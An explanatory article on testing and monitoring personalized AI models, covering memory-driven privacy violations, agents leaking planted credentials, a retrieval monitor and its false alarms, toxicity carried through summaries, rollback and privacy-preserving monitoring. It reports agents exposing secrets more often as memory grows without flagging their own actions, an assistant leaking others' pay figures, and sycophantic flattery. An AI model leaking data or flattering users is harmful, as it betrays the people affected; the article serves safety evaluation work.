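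The argument can fail when there is more than one possible refusal. Suppose the shared model gives a short refusal 49.5% of the time, a long refusal 49.5% of the time and a harmful answer 1% of the time, and β = 1. One common reward gives the short refusal 4 points and the long one −4, a second does the reverse, and both give the harmful answer 2. A user with only one of these rewards gets a harmful answer just 0.27% of the time, because that reward strongly favors one of the refusals. For a user whose reward is an equal mix of the two, both refusals score 0 and the harmful answer still scores 2, so the user gets a harmful answer 6.9% of the time. The provider would find the problem by checking the common rewards themselves, since each scores the harmful answer above one of the refusals.

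### How risk changes as memory accumulates

A version that passes its tests today may fail them in six months because its memory keeps growing. Luo and colleagues say that current evaluations of personalized models fail to capture long-term risks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, May 2026) measured one of these risks in office assistants that handle email, records and scheduling.

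Simply counting mistakes over time would not work. When the researchers ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated even without memory. The emails themselves had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse. The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory:

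1. They built the assistant's memory from the first part of a stream of messages and froze it.
2. They sent the assistant 40 fixed probes and saved none of them to memory.
3. They had the same model answer the same probes with no memory.
4. They blamed memory for a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from a retrieved memory.
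5. They rebuilt the memory with 200 more messages and repeated the test.

The streams came from a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar and real Enron mailboxes. None of the simulated messages was an attack. In one violation, the assistant processed emails offering one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. Its memory system condensed these offers into a range for "European staff", and the assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

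Violations caused by memory generally increased as the memory grew, but how much they increased varied across the eight memory systems the researchers tested. On the simulated streams, systems that searched widely through the whole history reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while one that favored recent messages often stayed at 10–20%. Rates on the Enron emails were lower. Shuffling the messages mostly preserved the increase, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

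These rates are much higher than a provider should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose probes on which at least one system had failed in a pilot run. Randomly chosen probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The automated judge also overcounted violations. In a sample checked by a person, it missed none, but only 81 of the 161 it attributed to memory were confirmed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every rate equally and so can't create the trend. That is plausible but not certain, because a longer memory may also return more records about the person asking, which the judge sometimes misclassified as leaks about someone else.

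A second experiment used exact string matching instead of the judge. The researchers put unique fake credentials in the files of two personal-agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and checked whether they appeared in the agent's answers, files or tool calls. The agents performed 20 routine developer tasks with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated history in memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, they exposed the credentials more often as the memory grew longer. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, so results from one platform may not hold for another. No agent ever flagged its own actions as unsafe.

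### Catching the problem before the answer

A memory can cause this kind of violation only if the system retrieves it, so a monitor can check the retrieved memories before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved memories. It also uses the age of the memories and how closely they match the request. On cases not used to train it, the monitor caught 97.0% of violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar.

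The monitor also raised many false alarms. The reported scores imply that roughly 54% of its warnings were correct at the medical practice and 40% at the registrar. That share would be much smaller in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. For example, if 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor would have flagged about 35% of the safe cases. With the same error rates, fewer than 3 in 100 warnings would be correct if only 1% of answers were violations.

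That would make the monitor useless for blocking answers, but providers could still use it to decide when to leave memories out. The researchers suggest removing the suspicious memories, answering without any memory, or sending the case for verification. An unnecessary warning would then usually just make the answer less personalized. The monitor still needs testing on the other dangers of memory. For example, a note that the user dislikes confirmation requests may be accurate and about the right person, so comparing names and details might not reveal anything wrong.

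### Harmful influence in memories that look safe

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) show in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* how scanning stored memories for harmful text can fail as a substitute for this monitoring. They simulated online discussions in which GPT-4o mini played every participant. They told the first participant to reply with hostility in one version of each discussion and constructively in the other. The later participants had neutral instructions and read a running summary of the discussion.

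A classifier scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual limit. Across 200 pairs of discussions, every summary scored below the limit, but replies written after the hostile opening averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 after the constructive one. The summaries had left out the insults but still conveyed the conflict.

Part of that gap came from the message participants were answering, which they read along with the summary. When they saw only the summary, the gap was still 0.097. The gap also varied by model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was only 0.015 even when participants saw both.

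For GPT-4o mini, cleanup worked much better before summarization than after. When participants saw both the summary and the previous message, rewriting toxic summaries reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, while removing or rewriting toxic messages before the model summarized them reduced it to less than 0.001. Part of this difference arises because the earlier filter also kept toxic messages out of the visible discussion. For Llama, controlling the memory alone reduced the already small gap to 0.003.

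Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate for deployed products. Toxicity is a narrow measure, and most users' memories do not come from staged arguments. But *The Memory Trap* also found that reading an agent's notes is a poor way to predict harm. A provider should filter conversations before condensing them into memory, then test how the model behaves with that memory loaded.

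### Matched tests with personalization on and off

When a provider compares a personalized version with the shared model, it needs to run both with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Otherwise it may mistake the effect of a different prompt or setting for an effect of personalization. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, found that the training seed and the amount of randomness in generation both affected safety scores, often substantially.

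Testing both models on the same requests also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that out of 300 harmful requests, the shared model answers 6 harmfully and the personalized version answers 15, including 5 of those 6. The models differ on 11 requests, and only the personalized version answered harmfully on 10 of them. If personalization made no difference, a split that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. If the 6 and 15 failures had come from two unrelated sets of requests, a difference that large would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

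For a version with both an adapter and a memory, the provider can test the model with both, with only the adapter, with only the memory, and with neither. The table shows harmful-response rates for an invented example.

| Weights | Without memory | With memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 1% | 3% |
| Personal adapter | 2% | 12% |

If the provider had tested the adapter and the memory separately, it would have found increases of 1 and 2 points and might have accepted both. Together they raise the rate by 11 points. The provider can find this only by testing the finished combination, though it could save the other three runs for versions that fail.

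A provider could complement these probes with tests on ordinary traffic, turning personalization off for a small, random share of conversations, with users' consent, and comparing the answers. Random assignment matters because people who choose to turn memory off probably differ from those who keep it on.

### Honesty and action probes

Refusal tests can miss a loss of honesty, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, so the provider needs separate honesty tests that use the user's actual context. If a memory shows that someone believes a false claim about nutrition, the provider should ask about that claim and check whether the model still corrects it. The provider should also ask the model to judge both sound and flawed work, to catch harshness as well as flattery.

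Long conversations may expose failures that single questions miss. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* covers the company's evaluations of sycophancy and of conversations about self-harm. According to a third-party summary, Anthropic also ran stress tests on real conversations, in which Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Yet according to the same summary, these models did better in a separate, open-source evaluation than all the other leading models tested in November 2025. A model can therefore score well on one kind of honesty test and poorly on another.

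Action probes need a sandbox, a copy of the agent's environment where mistakes do no damage. The provider can load the user's notes, ask the agent to make a fake payment, delete test files or run a script that can read fake credentials, and record whether the agent asked for each required confirmation. Planting unique strings like those in the OpenClaw experiment makes leaks easy to detect without an AI judge. The provider must discard everything in the sandbox afterwards, because a probe about approving a payment could otherwise end up in the agent's real memory of the user.

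Some of these tests already exist for shared models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on avoiding accidentally destroying data and on user confirmations during computer use. OpenAI says the results in its system cards come from offline tests unless noted otherwise. A provider could run the same tasks with samples of real or realistic memories loaded.

### Retests, records and rollback

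A provider should retest a version whenever its adapter, personal reward model, base model, system prompt, method for retrieving memories or anything else that affects its answers changes. The memory itself may change every day, so testing after every new note would be impractical. A provider could instead retest after a fixed amount of new material, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and immediately after a note that grants a permission or mentions a crisis.

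With each test result, a provider needs to record the version of each component, the memory at that moment, the sampling settings, and the versions of the probes and the judge. The probe and judge versions are easy to overlook, but without them a provider could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's safety check after an earlier one trained on the same data, with the same seed and settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

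The provider also needs a safe version to fall back on. This can be the shared model without the memory for context personalization, and the shared weights or the last adapter version that passed testing for an adapter. Turning off all personalization would also remove facts that call for more care, such as a user's eating disorder, so the fallback could keep a short list of those facts while dropping preferences and permissions.

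Rollback thresholds should reflect how serious the failure is. One set of usable instructions for a biological weapon should trigger the fallback at once. For milder failures, the provider could use the two-round test and restore the fallback after five failures in the second 100 probes. Run weekly, that test would wrongly flag about 4.5% of healthy versions over a year, so that rollback should be easy to reverse. For honesty and missed confirmations, the threshold should be based on how much more often a version fails than the shared model, because the shared model also makes mistakes.

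A second threshold should cover the whole population of versions. If about 1,000 versions normally fail each week and 1,500 fail after a new memory system goes live, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider should pause the rollout while it investigates, even if most of the failures are minor.

### Tracing an incident to its cause

When a user reports a harmful answer, the provider has to rebuild the version of the model that produced it. It can then remove one component at a time, such as a stored memory, and generate many new answers to the same request. If removing a memory usually eliminates the harmful answer, that memory probably contributed. If the shared model still gives the harmful answer with no personalization, the fault is in the shared safety layer, and correcting one user's version would leave everyone else exposed.

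Removing components one at a time can miss the cause of a mistake. If two memories are each enough to produce it, removing either one changes nothing. The provider would find such causes by starting from the shared model and adding components back, alone and in pairs. It should also check other users' versions for the component responsible, since a faulty shared adapter or summarizer could affect thousands of people who never report a problem.

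### The cost to privacy

Thorough monitoring requires processing some of a provider's most sensitive data. Automated probes can run without showing anyone a user's memories, but their results can still reveal private facts. If a version fails self-harm probes only when the user's memories are loaded, anyone who sees that result learns something about the user. A risk score based on signs of distress would create a new list of vulnerable people.

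A provider can reproduce an incident only if it keeps the memory as it was, but users reasonably expect a deleted memory to be gone. Erasing its copy of a deleted memory and keeping only the test results and component versions would protect the user better, but would leave some later incidents without a clear explanation.

Looking for patterns across many users exposes less about each person. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A language model extracts features such as the topic and language from each conversation. The system groups similar conversations, a model writes a title and summary for each group, and analysts explore the results. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

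Clio protects privacy in four ways. It tells the model that summarizes each conversation to leave out private details, discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, repeats the privacy instruction when summarizing the groups, and has a model remove any group summary that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this result is empirical and not a formal guarantee.

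Simpler systems can leak badly. *CanaryBench* (2026) planted secret strings in synthetic conversations and found them in 50 of 52 group summaries. Publishing summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and redacting recognizable identifiers removed all the leaks the test could measure.

The protection that discards small groups also hides failures that affect only one or a few users. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic used Clio to analyze 249,834 consumer conversations. A problem in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in that sample, barely enough to meet *CanaryBench*'s minimum even if every case landed in the same group. None of the 17 features recorded whether the user had memory turned on. Recording that, or the version of a shared adapter, would let a provider compare large groups of users without singling anyone out, but finding one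 person's damaged version would still require probes.

### What providers say they check

Fine-tuning services, which let business customers train their own copies of a model, come closest to testing versions separately. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each trained model in 13 categories, including harassment, advice on illegal acts and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks models that fail and tells customers which categories they failed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says such checks cover all fine-tuned models.

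All 13 categories concern the content of answers, and none covers sycophancy or an agent that skips a confirmation. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests. The guide describes a check at the end of training but no continued testing once the model is in use. OpenAI keeps only the checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, so customers have few earlier versions to return to.

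Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes two checks. Microsoft first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and then tests the finished model in simulated conversations for the same kinds of harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. To protect their privacy, Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable, so its records could not show a model getting gradually worse while still passing.

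These services show that automated testing of many versions is practical. OpenAI reported in 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service. By comparison, weekly updates for a million users would produce 52 million versions a year. OpenAI's *Model optimization* also lists DPO among the methods for GPT-4.1 models and recommends it for tone and style, so this commercial service closely resembles per-user preference optimization. But OpenAI is closing the service. Existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base model on January 14.

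The fine-tuning checks don't protect against problems caused by memory, because memories accumulate after training. Providers do make some adjustments for memory. For example, *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that Anthropic added new language to Claude's instructions when it introduced memory. But a provider can learn how well such instructions work for a particular user only by testing them with that user's memory, or one much like it.

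Business products have more advanced tools for keeping records and rolling back changes. Microsoft says its Foundry Agent Service gives each deployed version of an agent its own identity, keeps a version history, supports rollback and continuously evaluates quality and safety. A provider could extend this to personal agents, but it would have to treat a change in one user's stored memory as a new version.

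Anthropic also monitors individual accounts. *Building safeguards for Claude* says that the company's classifiers can add instructions for Claude during a conversation or, in a few cases, stop it from answering, and that the company investigates patterns of violations by account. These measures mainly target people who misuse the model. A user whose personalized version has started to encourage their gambling has broken no rule, so a search for user violations could easily miss the problem.
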